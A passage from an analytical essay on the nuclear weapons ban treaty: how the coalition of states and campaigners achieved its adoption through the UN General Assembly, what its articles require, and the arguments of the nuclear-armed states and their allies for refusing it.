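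Austria's pledge did not say that the gap needed a new treaty, so governments that were undecided about one could still endorse it. It took the phrase "effective measures" from Article VI of the NPT, so a government that endorsed it could say it was carrying out the older treaty rather than abandoning it. Because Austria asked others only to endorse a finished text, opponents had no chance to weaken it in a drafting committee.

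Other governments then began to sign the pledge, which showed the coalition roughly how many votes it had. More than 100 had endorsed it by the end of the NPT review conference in May 2015, and 127 eventually did, hardly any of them umbrella states.

The 2015 conference ended without a final document. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Because the conference customarily decided by consensus, their objection blocked the entire document, including the passages on humanitarian consequences. Many governments became much less patient with the NPT's procedures as a result.

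### Moving to a place where votes count

Disarmament treaties normally come out of the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva in which every member can block any decision, even one about the agenda. It has not produced a treaty since the mid-1990s. In 2010 the NPT's members agreed that the Conference should "immediately" set up a body to deal with nuclear disarmament, but five years later it still had not done so.

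*Banning the Bomb* (Krasno and Szeli, 2021) explains that the coalition took its proposal to the General Assembly because each of the UN's 193 members has one vote there and none has a veto. The Assembly cannot order a state to disarm, but it can convene a conference to negotiate a treaty. States had used it before to get around the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In 1996, after India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in Geneva, Australia took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it. Twenty years later, Australia opposed the coalition's proposal for a treaty banning the weapons themselves.

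The Assembly had already created a working group on disarmament in 2012, which met the following year and did not recommend a ban. In December 2015 it created another, open to all states. Ruff, a doctor and co-founder of ICAN, quotes its task as addressing the "concrete effective legal measures, legal provisions and norms" needed for a world without nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, but their allies did and argued for smaller steps.

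On the last day, in August 2016, the group was close to adopting by consensus a report that recorded both views. Australia objected and asked for a vote. In a forum that required consensus, the objection would have blocked the report. This group could decide by vote, so the majority amended the text to recommend negotiations in 2017 and adopted it by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions.

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then led a resolution to start the negotiations. It passed in committee in October 2016 by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 23 December by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions. All three counts fell, probably because few delegates were left in New York two days before Christmas. The United States had urged its NATO allies to vote no. The nuclear-armed states split in the October vote, however, with China, India and Pakistan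 abstaining and North Korea voting in favour.

The conference met in New York for a week in March 2017 and for three weeks in June and July, with the Costa Rican ambassador Elayne Whyte Gómez as president. On 7 July it adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, attended largely because its parliament insisted, and it voted against. Singapore abstained. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, so there the Dutch vote alone could have stopped the treaty.

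Under majority voting, the nuclear-armed states could not block the treaty, but they were free to ignore it because a treaty binds only the states that join. If they had taken part under consensus rules, they might have accepted some real obligations, but the text would almost certainly have contained no ban. The coalition preferred to adopt a ban without them.

A veto can also return at ratification. The 1996 test-ban treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and it is still not in force because several, including the United States, have refused. The nuclear ban's drafters avoided this by requiring ratification by any 50 states.

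This case calls for some adjustment to Sears's theory that claims for humanity depend on how the great powers see the danger. The coalition made the law without the great powers' consent, but disarmament still depends on it. The international relations scholar Hanson similarly thinks that stepping outside the NPT gave states without nuclear weapons an ability to act that they had lacked. She expects the treaty to struggle to change what the nuclear-armed states do, and sees its value mainly in its long-term influence.

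### Prohibit first: ICAN's theory and its models

The nuclear-weapon states and their allies usually put prohibition near the end of the disarmament process. In their view, governments should first end nuclear tests, stop making material for bombs, reduce arsenals and improve relations, and a general ban can follow once few weapons are left. ICAN argued that willing states should prohibit the weapons now. The ban would help to stigmatize the weapons by making it shameful to possess or use them, so the holders would lose standing even though the law did not bind them. Elimination would come last, when the holders had found the weapons more of a burden than an asset.

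ICAN expected stigma to reach governments outside the treaty in several ways. Banks and pension funds might stop investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. Politicians in allied countries would have to explain to voters why they rely on weapons that most of the world has outlawed. Officials in the nuclear-armed states might find it harder to describe their arsenals as responsible. Krasno and Szeli similarly describe the short-term aim as making the weapons more damaging to a state's political standing and reputation. None of this requires a nuclear-armed state to sign the treaty, but all of it works better in democracies than in Russia, China or North Korea.

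The theory came from two earlier campaigns. In 2005 the Malaysian doctor Ron McCoy proposed a nuclear campaign modelled on the one against landmines, and suggested the name ICAN. The landmine campaigners had worked with Canada and other sympathetic governments, left the consensus forum that was delaying them, and won both a treaty and the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997. Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, many of which don't explode until someone picks them up. That treaty followed in 2008.

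There is decent evidence that these bans influenced states that never joined them. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine treaty, but legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared, and American forces hardly used them for decades. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing the political climate as one reason.

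But landmines are much easier to give up than nuclear weapons. Mines and cluster munitions injured civilians every year, which kept the harm in view, and armies had other weapons that could do much the same job. No government believed that its survival depended on them. The stigma has also weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. In 2025 Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty, and five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. If fear of invasion can make governments take back landmines, it is a serious problem for a theory that depends on their giving up nuclear weapons.

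The coalition also cited the bans on biological and chemical weapons as precedents. The Mexican chair at Nayarit said that in the past "weapons have been eliminated after they have been outlawed", and Kmentt makes the same comparison. The sequence is broadly right, since governments banned the use of poison gas and germs in war in 1925, long before they agreed to destroy their stocks. But the United States and the Soviet Union helped negotiate the later treaties, and in the chemical case they had already agreed with each other to destroy most of their stockpiles. These examples show that prohibition can help governments that are ready to disarm, but they are much weaker evidence for what a prohibition can do when the owners oppose it.

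### Who did the work

The core governments did what only governments can do, such as hosting conferences, sponsoring resolutions and voting. The Red Cross contributed authority because it is officially neutral, has a recognised role in humanitarian law and had treated victims in Hiroshima. *Price too high*, an article in its journal, describes a "deep responsibility" to draw attention to the consequences of nuclear weapons. Campaigners supplied arguments and pressure, and tracked which governments were wavering. They could also say things that diplomats from small countries were reluctant to say to American ambassadors.

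Norway deliberately helped to build the partnership. Ritchie and Egeland report that the founders of the initiative found most existing disarmament organisations too cautious, partly because many depended on money from nuclear-armed states, their allies or American foundations. Norway therefore paid for research at UNIDIR and at an institute in Oslo, and funded several campaign groups. ICAN, then fairly small, received help to open an office in Geneva and became Norway's official partner for the Oslo conference. By 2017 it was a coalition of several hundred organisations in more than 100 countries.

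Norway, a NATO member, had helped to build the campaign. It elected a more conservative government in September 2013, voted against the negotiations in 2016 and stayed away from them in 2017. By then the coalition could manage without Norway, because Austria, Mexico and other governments had taken over. A movement with only one government sponsor might not have survived the election.

*The Diplomacy of Resistance* takes its title from Ritchie and Egeland's name for this whole effort. They mean an organised challenge to an established order that works through official diplomacy, by a mixed group of states and organisations with different motives. To explain why it took the form it did, they borrow a distinction between four kinds of power:

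- Compulsory power is direct control over others, for example by military threats.
- Institutional power works through rules and organisations, as when the NPT permits five states to have what it denies to the rest.
- Structural power comes from a privileged position, such as a permanent seat on the Security Council.
- Productive power shapes what people regard as normal or sensible, including the belief that nuclear deterrence keeps the peace.

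The coalition could not match the nuclear-armed states' armies or privileges, so it began by describing nuclear weapons as a humanitarian danger. It repeated this until many governments treated it as the natural way to discuss the weapons. It then used the UN's rules to turn the idea into law.

The language became more defiant as the coalition grew. At the 2015 review South Africa compared the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states to apartheid. ICAN's supporters posted pictures of Princess Leia, the rebel leader in *Star Wars*. Diplomats from small states were used to hearing that nuclear policy was a matter for others, and the pictures seem to have been meant to tell them that it was theirs too. Ritchie and Egeland quote the Jamaican diplomat Shorna-Kay Richards, who said in 2016, "We have agency."

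Ritchie and Egeland are sympathetic to the movement, but they point out that it had its own hierarchy. A few well-funded groups and governments largely set its direction, and campaigners who doubted the ban usually ended up outside it. This probably made the movement more effective, but it also meant hearing fewer objections before the negotiations began. Ritchie and Egeland are less convincing when they count moral criticism of the nuclear-armed states as a form of compulsory power, because a government can ignore criticism in a way it cannot ignore an invasion. They themselves accept that the coalition cannot change nuclear policies directly, and they expected the NPT's members to stay divided for some time.

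In October 2017 ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize for drawing attention to the consequences of nuclear weapons and for its work on the treaty. Beatrice Fihn, by then its director, accepted the prize in Oslo with Setsuko Thurlow, the survivor from Hiroshima. The American, British and French ambassadors stayed away from the ceremony.

### What the treaty forbids

The treaty's twenty articles fill a few pages in *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a reprint for diplomats. Members may not make reservations, so a government cannot join while exempting itself from parts it dislikes.

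Under Article 1, members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer or receive nuclear weapons. This changed little for most members, because they had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, but three other prohibitions go further.

Members may not use nuclear weapons or threaten to use them. The first draft, in May 2017, prohibited only use, and some delegations thought a ban on threats unnecessary because the UN Charter already forbids threats of force. Others wanted the ban because deterrence consists of a threat, and they prevailed. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons if its survival was at stake, but Article 1 of the treaty forbids members to use them even then.

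Countries that join the ban treaty may not allow anyone to station nuclear weapons on their territory. The NPT permits this as long as the owner keeps control, and under that reading American bombs have remained in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. None of these countries could join the ban treaty without having the bombs removed.

They also may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty forbids. This is the vaguest of the three and potentially the broadest, but it plainly rules out helping to plan a nuclear strike. Lawyers disagree about whether an ally could stay in NATO and merely decline to take part in nuclear matters. The drafters did not specifically mention financing nuclear weapons or letting them pass through a member's waters, although some delegations wanted both in the text.

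### How a nuclear-armed state could join

Article 4 offers two routes. A state can destroy its weapons first and join afterwards, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six bombs before joining the NPT in 1991. An international authority then checks that the programme is gone.

Alternatively, a state can join while it still has the weapons. It must take them off operational status immediately and submit a plan within 60 days for destroying them and closing or converting the facilities. It negotiates the plan with the international authority, and the other members must approve it. The treaty left the deadline for destruction to the members' first meeting, which in 2022 set it at ten years, with a possible extension of up to five. A state that hosts another country's weapons can also join with them still on its territory, but must have them removed promptly.

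The drafters did not name the international authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, is experienced in tracking nuclear material. It has much less experience with warheads, whose designs their owners keep secret even from allies.

A state can withdraw from the treaty on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. If it is at war when the 12 months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The NPT requires only three months' notice and has no wartime condition. The ban treaty is therefore harder to leave lawfully in a crisis, which is the purpose of the clause but also gives a nervous government a reason not to join.

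### Victims and contaminated land

Articles 6 and 7 come from the humanitarian side of the campaign, and their closest model was the cluster munitions treaty. Members must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people in their jurisdiction harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. They must also take steps to clean up contaminated land. Other members must help if they can.

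The treaty places the main duty to care for victims on the country where they live, even if another country exploded the bomb, so that survivors can claim care from their own government. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out hundreds of tests, has joined, and so has Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested. Article 7 also gives members that have used or tested nuclear weapons a responsibility to help the affected countries, but no state that has tested them has joined.

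Article 6 is hard on poor countries. The Marshall Islands, where the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices, voted for the treaty in 2017 but has not joined, partly out of concern that the article would shift the burden onto the victims' own state. The article says that it does not affect other states' duties, which helps in principle but provides no funding.

### A short ban or a full disarmament convention

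The drafters mainly had to decide how much the treaty should cover. For years many campaigners and most developing countries had wanted a full convention, like the campaigners' model from the 1990s, which would also set out how to dismantle the weapons, in what order and under whose inspection. CNDP's *Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2017), a campaign report on the 2010 NPT conference, records their disappointment that governments would not begin work on one. The conference only took note of the UN Secretary-General's proposal to consider such a convention, or a set of separate agreements, with strong verification.

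ICAN had also wanted a convention at first, but over the next few years it came to favour a short prohibition. Much of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, accepted this as an interim step. The states that were already willing could negotiate a prohibition by themselves in four weeks of talks, whereas a convention would need the nuclear-armed states, because only they could say how many warheads they had and let inspectors see them.

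The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a long annex on verification and a permanent body of inspectors, and any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another it suspects. The nuclear ban, by contrast, has no inspectorate of its own. When members disagree about compliance, they are to consult each other, and a meeting of members may offer its help. The title of Krasno and Szeli's chapter on the treaty's text refers to strong obligations and weak enforcement.

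Even for members without nuclear weapons, the inspection rules are uneven. Article 3 requires them to keep whatever IAEA safeguards they already have and to accept at least the agency's standard agreement. They do not have to adopt the Additional Protocol, a stricter arrangement that helps inspectors look for undeclared activities. Kmentt answers that most states already have the protocol and that the treaty now obliges them to keep it. This is a fair reply for those states, but the rest still have no obligation to adopt it. A former nuclear-armed state would face a higher standard because its agreement must give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material.

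The most serious loss concerns cheating. Suppose two rivals disarm but one secretly keeps ten bombs. Those bombs would matter far more than they do now, when each side has hundreds or thousands. A government considering disarmament would want to know how inspectors would find them and what would happen next. A full convention would have had to answer both questions. The ban puts them off until a nuclear-armed state decides to join.

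A convention was probably not available, though. At Vienna in 2014, the American delegation said it did not support a convention, a ban, or a fixed timetable for elimination. States without nuclear weapons could have written detailed rules for dismantling warheads, but the states that owned them would have stayed out of that treaty too. Inspectors also still have no fully tested way to confirm that a warhead is real without learning secrets about its design. The drafters gave up a detailed plan for disarmament, but that plan probably would not have led to any.

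Article 8 lets the treaty's members agree on further measures, including additional protocols, for the verified and irreversible elimination of nuclear-weapon programmes. To write a useful protocol, they would need at least one nuclear-armed state willing to talk.

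## Why the nuclear-armed states and their allies refuse

None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the ban treaty's negotiations, and none has since shown interest in joining. They acknowledge that a nuclear war would be catastrophic, but Kmentt complains that they did so only in general terms and criticised the idea of a ban whenever the coalition raised the consequences. Their official statements support his complaint, with very little about bystanders and a great deal about deterrence, alliances and the NPT. But the statements also contain serious arguments against the treaty, and the coalition has answered some much better than others.

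### The statements of refusal

The five nuclear-weapon states decided together to stay away from the two-day Oslo conference in 2013. According to the British think tank BASIC (2018), some of them had earlier indicated that they would go, but French objections in particular led the group to take a common position. They agreed to say that the conference would "divert discussion away from practical steps" towards further reductions. Joanne Adamson, the British ambassador in Geneva, whom Schmitt quotes, preferred a step-by-step approach that included every state with nuclear weapons. Her Russian and Chinese colleagues feared that the meeting would distract the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that works by consensus. Campaigners at Reaching Critical Will replied that this body had done no substantive work for more than 15 years.

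The objections became more specific in October 2016. A week before the UN committee voted on starting negotiations, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper, later leaked, on how a ban could affect their defence. Washington called efforts to ban nuclear weapons or delegitimise deterrence "fundamentally at odds" with NATO's policies (quoted in ICAN 2016). It asked its allies to vote no rather than abstain, and to stay out of any negotiations that followed.

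American officials also warned that a ban could affect states that never joined it, even before it entered into force. A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose, even before ratifying it. A commenter on Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016) doubted that this duty could override a signatory's existing defence treaties. PAX (2016), a Dutch peace organisation, describes a further worry that a signatory might have to publicly reject American promises to defend it with nuclear weapons.

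Supporters of the ban welcomed the paper. ICAN pointed out that Washington had dismissed a ban without the nuclear-armed states as meaningless, and was now describing serious military effects. The two positions are compatible, because a treaty could leave every Russian and Chinese warhead in place and still make it harder for American forces to protect Estonia. That would be the worst possible result from Washington's point of view. Still, the paper shows that American officials expected the ban to matter.

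On 7 July 2017, the day the UN conference adopted the treaty, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They called membership incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. UN News' *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that the conference's president, Elayne Whyte Gómez, replied that the NPT also had few members at first and that circumstances change. France and China did not join the NPT until 1992, but they joined as recognised nuclear-weapon states and gave up no weapons, so the precedent is not very encouraging for the ban treaty.

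NATO's members jointly rejected the treaty on 20 September 2017, the day it opened for signature. In October 2018, Russia and China joined the United States, Britain and France in rejecting it. Their *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the UK government, said that the ban would not bind them and did not contribute to customary international law. Such agreement was rare, and it came only days after President Trump announced that the United States would leave a missile treaty with Russia.

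Customary law binds states, even where no treaty applies, through rules that most states follow and regard as obligatory. A state that keeps objecting while such a rule is forming can usually avoid being bound by it. Steven Hill, a former legal adviser to NATO, examines this "persistent objector" strategy in *NATO and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2021). The strategy helps explain why the refusals are so repetitive, since each new statement puts the objection on record again.

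In October 2020, as the treaty approached its fiftieth ratification, the United States urged countries that had joined to withdraw, according to an Associated Press report on Click2Houston. That December, NATO said its members "reject any attempt to delegitimise nuclear deterrence".

### Seven decades without a great-power war

Christopher Ford, then responsible for weapons of mass destruction at the US National Security Council, made the fullest official case against the ban in an August 2017 speech, *Responding to the "Ban"* (Ford, 2017). He argued that American and allied nuclear weapons have prevented war between the great powers and stopped aggressors from redrawing borders in Europe and Asia. The great powers fought two world wars in the 31 years before Hiroshima and have fought none since. Anyone who wants to remove the weapons should therefore be able to say what would keep the peace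 without them. NATO's members added in 2020 that the world would not be safer if their challengers had nuclear weapons and they did not.

Ford's claim about borders is too broad, because Russia had annexed Crimea three years before he spoke. Ukraine had no nuclear-armed ally, so the annexation is consistent with the narrower claim that nobody has invaded a NATO member in Europe. Euronews (2022) reports that in January 2022 all five nuclear-weapon states, including Russia, affirmed that their arsenals should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war". Seven weeks later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and used nuclear threats to discourage other countries from intervening.

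Kmentt replies that bystanders would suffer if deterrence failed, though they never agreed to take that risk. This is a fair complaint, but it does not give countries such as Poland or South Korea another means of protection.

### Better security first

NATO's leaders regretted in 2016 that the conditions for disarmament were "not favourable today", and NATO repeated this when it rejected the ban a year later. In a July 2017 statement, reproduced in Pacific Sentinel's *USA* (2017), the US State Department listed its own conditions: a transformed security environment, a consensus-based approach that included the nuclear-armed states, rigorous verification, and "swift and sure enforcement" against cheats. The most urgent obstacle that year was North Korea, which tested its largest bomb in September. Hill adds Russia's violation of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, its new kinds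 of nuclear weapon and its military exercises. NATO began to mention China more explicitly only around 2020.

The reasoning behind these conditions is sensible. Governments keep nuclear weapons partly because they fear other states, and that fear would remain after the weapons were abolished. Two disarmed rivals that still distrusted each other could both start rebuilding in the next crisis. Each would then have a reason to strike before the other finished, which might be more dangerous than a stable balance between large arsenals.

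Kmentt answers that some state will always feel less secure than another, so the nuclear-armed states will always have an excuse to wait. He thinks a more dangerous world makes disarmament more urgent. He also denies that the coalition ever saw the ban as a solution to every security problem or wanted to pursue disarmament without considering those problems.

The historical record partly supports both sides. Arms control has often worked between enemies. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the first limits on Soviet and American missiles came during the Vietnam War. Deep cuts came only once relations improved under Mikhail Gorbachev, as the security-first view would predict. But conditions in the 1990s were about as favourable as they are likely to get, and none of the five drew up a plan for reaching zero during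 that decade.

They have also never said how to recognise the right conditions. In 2018 the five called gradual disarmament a "proven approach", citing past reductions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The two countries now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). The gradual approach may have worked in the past, but it is not currently producing reductions that other states can verify.

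### No warhead removed

Nearly every official refusal since 2017 has included the claim that the ban will not eliminate a single nuclear weapon. Kmentt calls this circular, because the nuclear-armed states refuse to join on the grounds that the treaty will achieve nothing, and it achieves nothing because they refuse to join. His logic is right, but the coalition's plan depends on its opponents changing their minds, so the coalition needs to explain why they would. For that explanation, it relies on ICAN's theory of stigma.

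The criticism of verification is harder to dismiss. Ford complained that the treaty lacks rules for checking disarmament and that it holds most members to an inspection standard from 1972, under which inspectors check the nuclear material a country declares. Iraq was under an agreement based on that standard in the 1980s while it ran a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. Inspectors discovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, and that failure led to the stricter Additional Protocol.

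Some of the negotiators shared Ford's concern. *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that Sweden and Switzerland wanted the treaty to refer to the Additional Protocol, but Brazil opposed making a voluntary agreement compulsory. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, defends the result in *Breakthrough or Breakpoint?* (2017), a collection of essays from the European Leadership Network. He would have preferred stricter rules, and the treaty still lacks them, but he thinks it unsurprising that states without nuclear weapons refused new inspections when the nuclear-armed states offered no disarmament in return.

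Ford's legal objections vary in quality. He argued that the treaty cannot express a rule against possession, since it allows a state to join while it still has nuclear weapons. But the Chemical Weapons Convention also let states join with stockpiles and gave them years to destroy the weapons, and nobody concludes that chemical weapons are therefore lawful.

His argument was stronger when he warned that a nuclear-armed member might be unable to help remove another country's weapons. In the 1990s Russia took back the Soviet warheads left in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, but the ban forbids its members to receive nuclear weapons from anyone. The members could probably add an exception in a later protocol.

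Ford also criticised the treaty's limit on withdrawing during a war, which he thought might require "national suicide" of a small country under attack. How much this worries a government will depend largely on its neighbours.

### Allies who might build their own

Defenders of extended deterrence argue that it prevents nuclear proliferation as well as war, because an ally that trusts American protection has less reason to build a bomb. South Korea is probably the best example. It began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops, and joined the NPT in 1975 under American pressure. In January 2023 its president said the country might build its own weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. Three months later the United States gave South Korea a larger role in consultations about nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to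 the NPT.

If the ban weakened such arrangements, it could encourage the proliferation it is meant to stop. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) described more immediate effects. European countries that host American bombs might face pressure to return them, or to let the aircraft that carry them wear out without replacement. NATO might also reopen old arguments about nuclear weapons just when it needed a united response to Russian threats. The fear about aircraft has not come true so far, since Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands have all ordered the American F-35.

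Kimball thinks American officials confuse nuclear protection with protection in general. An ally can rely on American troops, aircraft and ships without planning for nuclear war or storing American bombs. He argues that the bombs in Europe add no meaningful military capability and give Russia a justification for keeping its own short-range nuclear weapons. South Korea's experience partly supports his argument, because the United States removed its last nuclear weapons from the country in 1991 and the alliance survived. But the American promise to use nuclear weapons in South Korea's defence remained, and South Korea would also have to stop relying on that promise if it joined the ban treaty.

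Kmentt replies that the nuclear-armed states encourage proliferation by constantly advertising how useful their weapons are. If Poland and Japan need nuclear protection, other countries in dangerous regions can reasonably conclude that they need it too, and most of them have no ally to provide it. American protection may stop a few capable allies from building a bomb and also, by its example, make the bomb more attractive to everyone else. The first effect is easier to document because it concerns a handful of governments whose programmes historians can study.

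### Pressure on democracies

Critics also object that stigma puts more pressure on democracies than on autocracies. Ford accused the ban's supporters of a "pernicious false equivalency" between the Western nuclear powers and undemocratic states that want to overturn the existing order. Hill notes that ICAN had partner organisations in 103 countries at the end of 2020, but only two in Russia, two in China and none in North Korea.

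Kmentt replies that the treaty is directed at nuclear weapons, not at any particular state or alliance. He regards open argument as a natural part of democracy and points out that progress on human rights and climate change has also tended to begin in democratic countries.

That concedes most of the critics' point. The comparison with climate change is not reassuring, because Britain would be no easier to invade if it cut its carbon emissions and Russia did not. The treaty treats all states alike and allows rivals to join on the same day. But the pressure to join is very unequal, and a Western government could reasonably worry about being the only one to give in, though so far none has come close to doing so.

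### Has the ban damaged the NPT?

The five nuclear-weapon states said in 2018 that the ban "contradicts, and risks undermining, the NPT". Ford had predicted several ways this could happen. Arguments over disarmament would take up time that NPT meetings and the IAEA need for stopping new weapons programmes. Governments would come to accept the weaker inspection standard as good enough. Some states might even leave the NPT and belong only to the ban.

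The coalition regards the ban as supporting the NPT. The Brazilian diplomat Sergio Duarte, a former head of disarmament at the UN, calls it an "offspring" of the NPT and a complement to it (Duarte (2017), in *The Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*). Fihn said for ICAN in 2020 that a ban carries out what the NPT already requires. Kmentt thought it insulting to accuse Ireland, which first proposed the idea behind the NPT, or South Africa, which gave up its bombs before joining, of undermining the treaty. He also finds the complaint that the ban is divisive circular, since it is divisive only because the nuclear-armed states dislike it. This last reply is a little too easy, because the coalition knew before it began that those states would dislike the ban.

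The most serious prediction has not come true. No state has left the NPT for the ban, and the UN listed 191 parties to it in both 2017 and 2026.

The NPT's review conferences provide another test, since all three held after 2010 ended without an agreed document. The 2015 conference, held two years before the ban existed, failed over the Middle East rather than the humanitarian campaign. The 2005 conference had also collapsed, before anyone had organised the Humanitarian Initiative.

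The ban was in force by August 2022, and the draft conclusions of that year's conference mentioned it. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states did not block the document. Russia did, because it referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops had occupied.

The 2026 conference, held in New York in April and May, failed mainly over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text forward for adoption.

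According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), that final draft still referred to the ban treaty, and the American representative said afterwards that his government had been ready to accept the draft. The United States will not join the ban treaty, but by 2026 it was evidently willing to accept an NPT document that mentioned it.

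The ban therefore caused none of the three failures. It could still have done harm that is harder to see, for example by using up diplomats' time or making each side more suspicious of the other, but there is no way to test this. The five nuclear-weapon states, however, did much to strip the 2026 text of substance. Flatoff and Kimball, who both work for an organisation that favours disarmament, report that these states cooperated to remove specific commitments. The early draft had called disarmament urgent, criticised the expansion and modernisation of arsenals, and mentioned a successor to New START, but none of this remained. Ireland, speaking for six countries that have long pressed for disarmament, complained that states without nuclear weapons had shown far more flexibility than those with them.

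In 2020 NATO called the NPT "the only credible path to nuclear disarmament". After the 2026 conference the American representative wondered whether the review process had lost its relevance, and blamed Iran. The NPT remains in force whether or not its parties agree at review conferences. But states without nuclear weapons are supposed to use the review process to hold the states that have them to Article VI, and the next conference will not meet until 2031.

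### How Russia, China, India and Pakistan differ

Russia agrees with the Western powers that disarmament should be gradual, but it has different fears. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, explains in his chapter of *Breakthrough or Breakpoint?* that Moscow lost faith in international rules in 1999, when NATO bombed Serbia without the Security Council's permission. Russia's veto had turned out to be weaker than it thought. It also faced stronger conventional forces in NATO and, though officials rarely mention it, a powerful neighbour in China, so it came to see nuclear weapons as its only dependable guarantee of security.

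Mikhail Ulyanov, then head of arms control at the Russian foreign ministry, said in 2017 that nuclear weapons help to maintain international security, and that removing them suddenly could destabilise it. Russia wants any further reductions to cover missile defence, long-range conventional weapons and weapons in space, and wants the other nuclear-weapon states to take part. The United States has preferred to negotiate about nuclear weapons alone. So the gradual process that both countries recommend to the ban's supporters had already stalled because the two disagreed about what it should include.

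During the Cold War, NATO relied on nuclear weapons for much the same reason, because it expected to lose a conventional war against the Soviet Union. Sokov describes Russia's later doctrine, which allows limited nuclear use against a large conventional attack, as a modified version of NATO's old one. A ban on nuclear weapons alone would benefit the country with the best conventional forces, currently the United States. The coalition has no specific answer to this, although the nuclear-armed states could hardly expect the treaty to provide one when they refused to help negotiate it.

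China has kept some distance from the other four. It abstained in October 2016 when they voted against starting negotiations, and announced only shortly before the talks that it would not take part, as Exchange Monitor reports. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, which is closer to the coalition's thinking than anything the other four offer. Raymond Wang and Tong Zhao argued in 2017 that China could stay outside the treaty and still work with its supporters, but a year later China signed the joint refusal instead.

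China mainly argues that the states with the largest arsenals should disarm first. At the 2026 NPT conference, its representative, Sun Xiaobo, said that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others, and that China had no interest in the multilateral talks Washington proposed. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, but it has been building them quickly, so its argument is less convincing than it was in 2016.

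India and Pakistan attended all three humanitarian conferences but boycotted the treaty negotiations, as the Pakistani scholar Bukhari (2025) recounts in *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW)*. They can hardly complain that the ban harms the NPT, since both have always refused to join it and India has long called it discriminatory. After the ban was adopted, India said it preferred a comprehensive and verifiable convention negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament. Every member of the Conference has a veto, so this commits India to very little. Pakistan said that any disarmament effort had to take account of each state's vital security interests. Its main concern is India's larger conventional army, so its position is rather like Russia's.

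### The allies' alternative

Umbrella states mostly defended what they called a progressive approach, which kept prohibition near the end of the process but let governments pursue several of the earlier practical measures at the same time. They set it out at the UN working group in 2016, where many US allies opposed an immediate ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Momentum Builds for Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2016).

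In a February 2016 statement that Kmentt quotes, Germany argued that it was not realistic to expect effective disarmament without engaging the states that have the weapons. In a United Nations record from October 2016, a delegate who preferred practical steps conceded that there was "no quick fix" and called the action plan agreed at the 2010 NPT conference the gold standard.

Most of these measures were proposed long ago and have not been carried out. The test-ban treaty is still not in force after thirty years, and talks on ending the production of bomb material have never properly begun. Flatoff and Kimball report that the United States tried to remove language supporting the test-ban treaty at the 2026 NPT conference, though most other states insisted on keeping it. The allies are right that only the nuclear-armed states can dismantle their warheads. But the allies' approach depends on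 those states' cooperation as much as the ban does, and it puts less pressure on them to cooperate.

### The Netherlands and the limits of NATO membership

The Dutch government was the only one in NATO to abstain on the 2016 resolution, and it joined the negotiations under pressure from its parliament. In July 2017 it asked for a vote when the conference could have adopted the treaty by consensus. According to Sanders-Zakre, its delegates said they voted no because the treaty was incompatible with their NATO obligations, parts of it were impossible to verify, and it could undermine the NPT.

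Better drafting might have resolved the second objection and perhaps the third, but only a change in NATO's policy or the ban's central purpose could have removed the first. The Dutch air force trains to deliver American nuclear bombs stored in the Netherlands, so the Dutch government was unlikely to accept the treaty whatever the other delegates offered.

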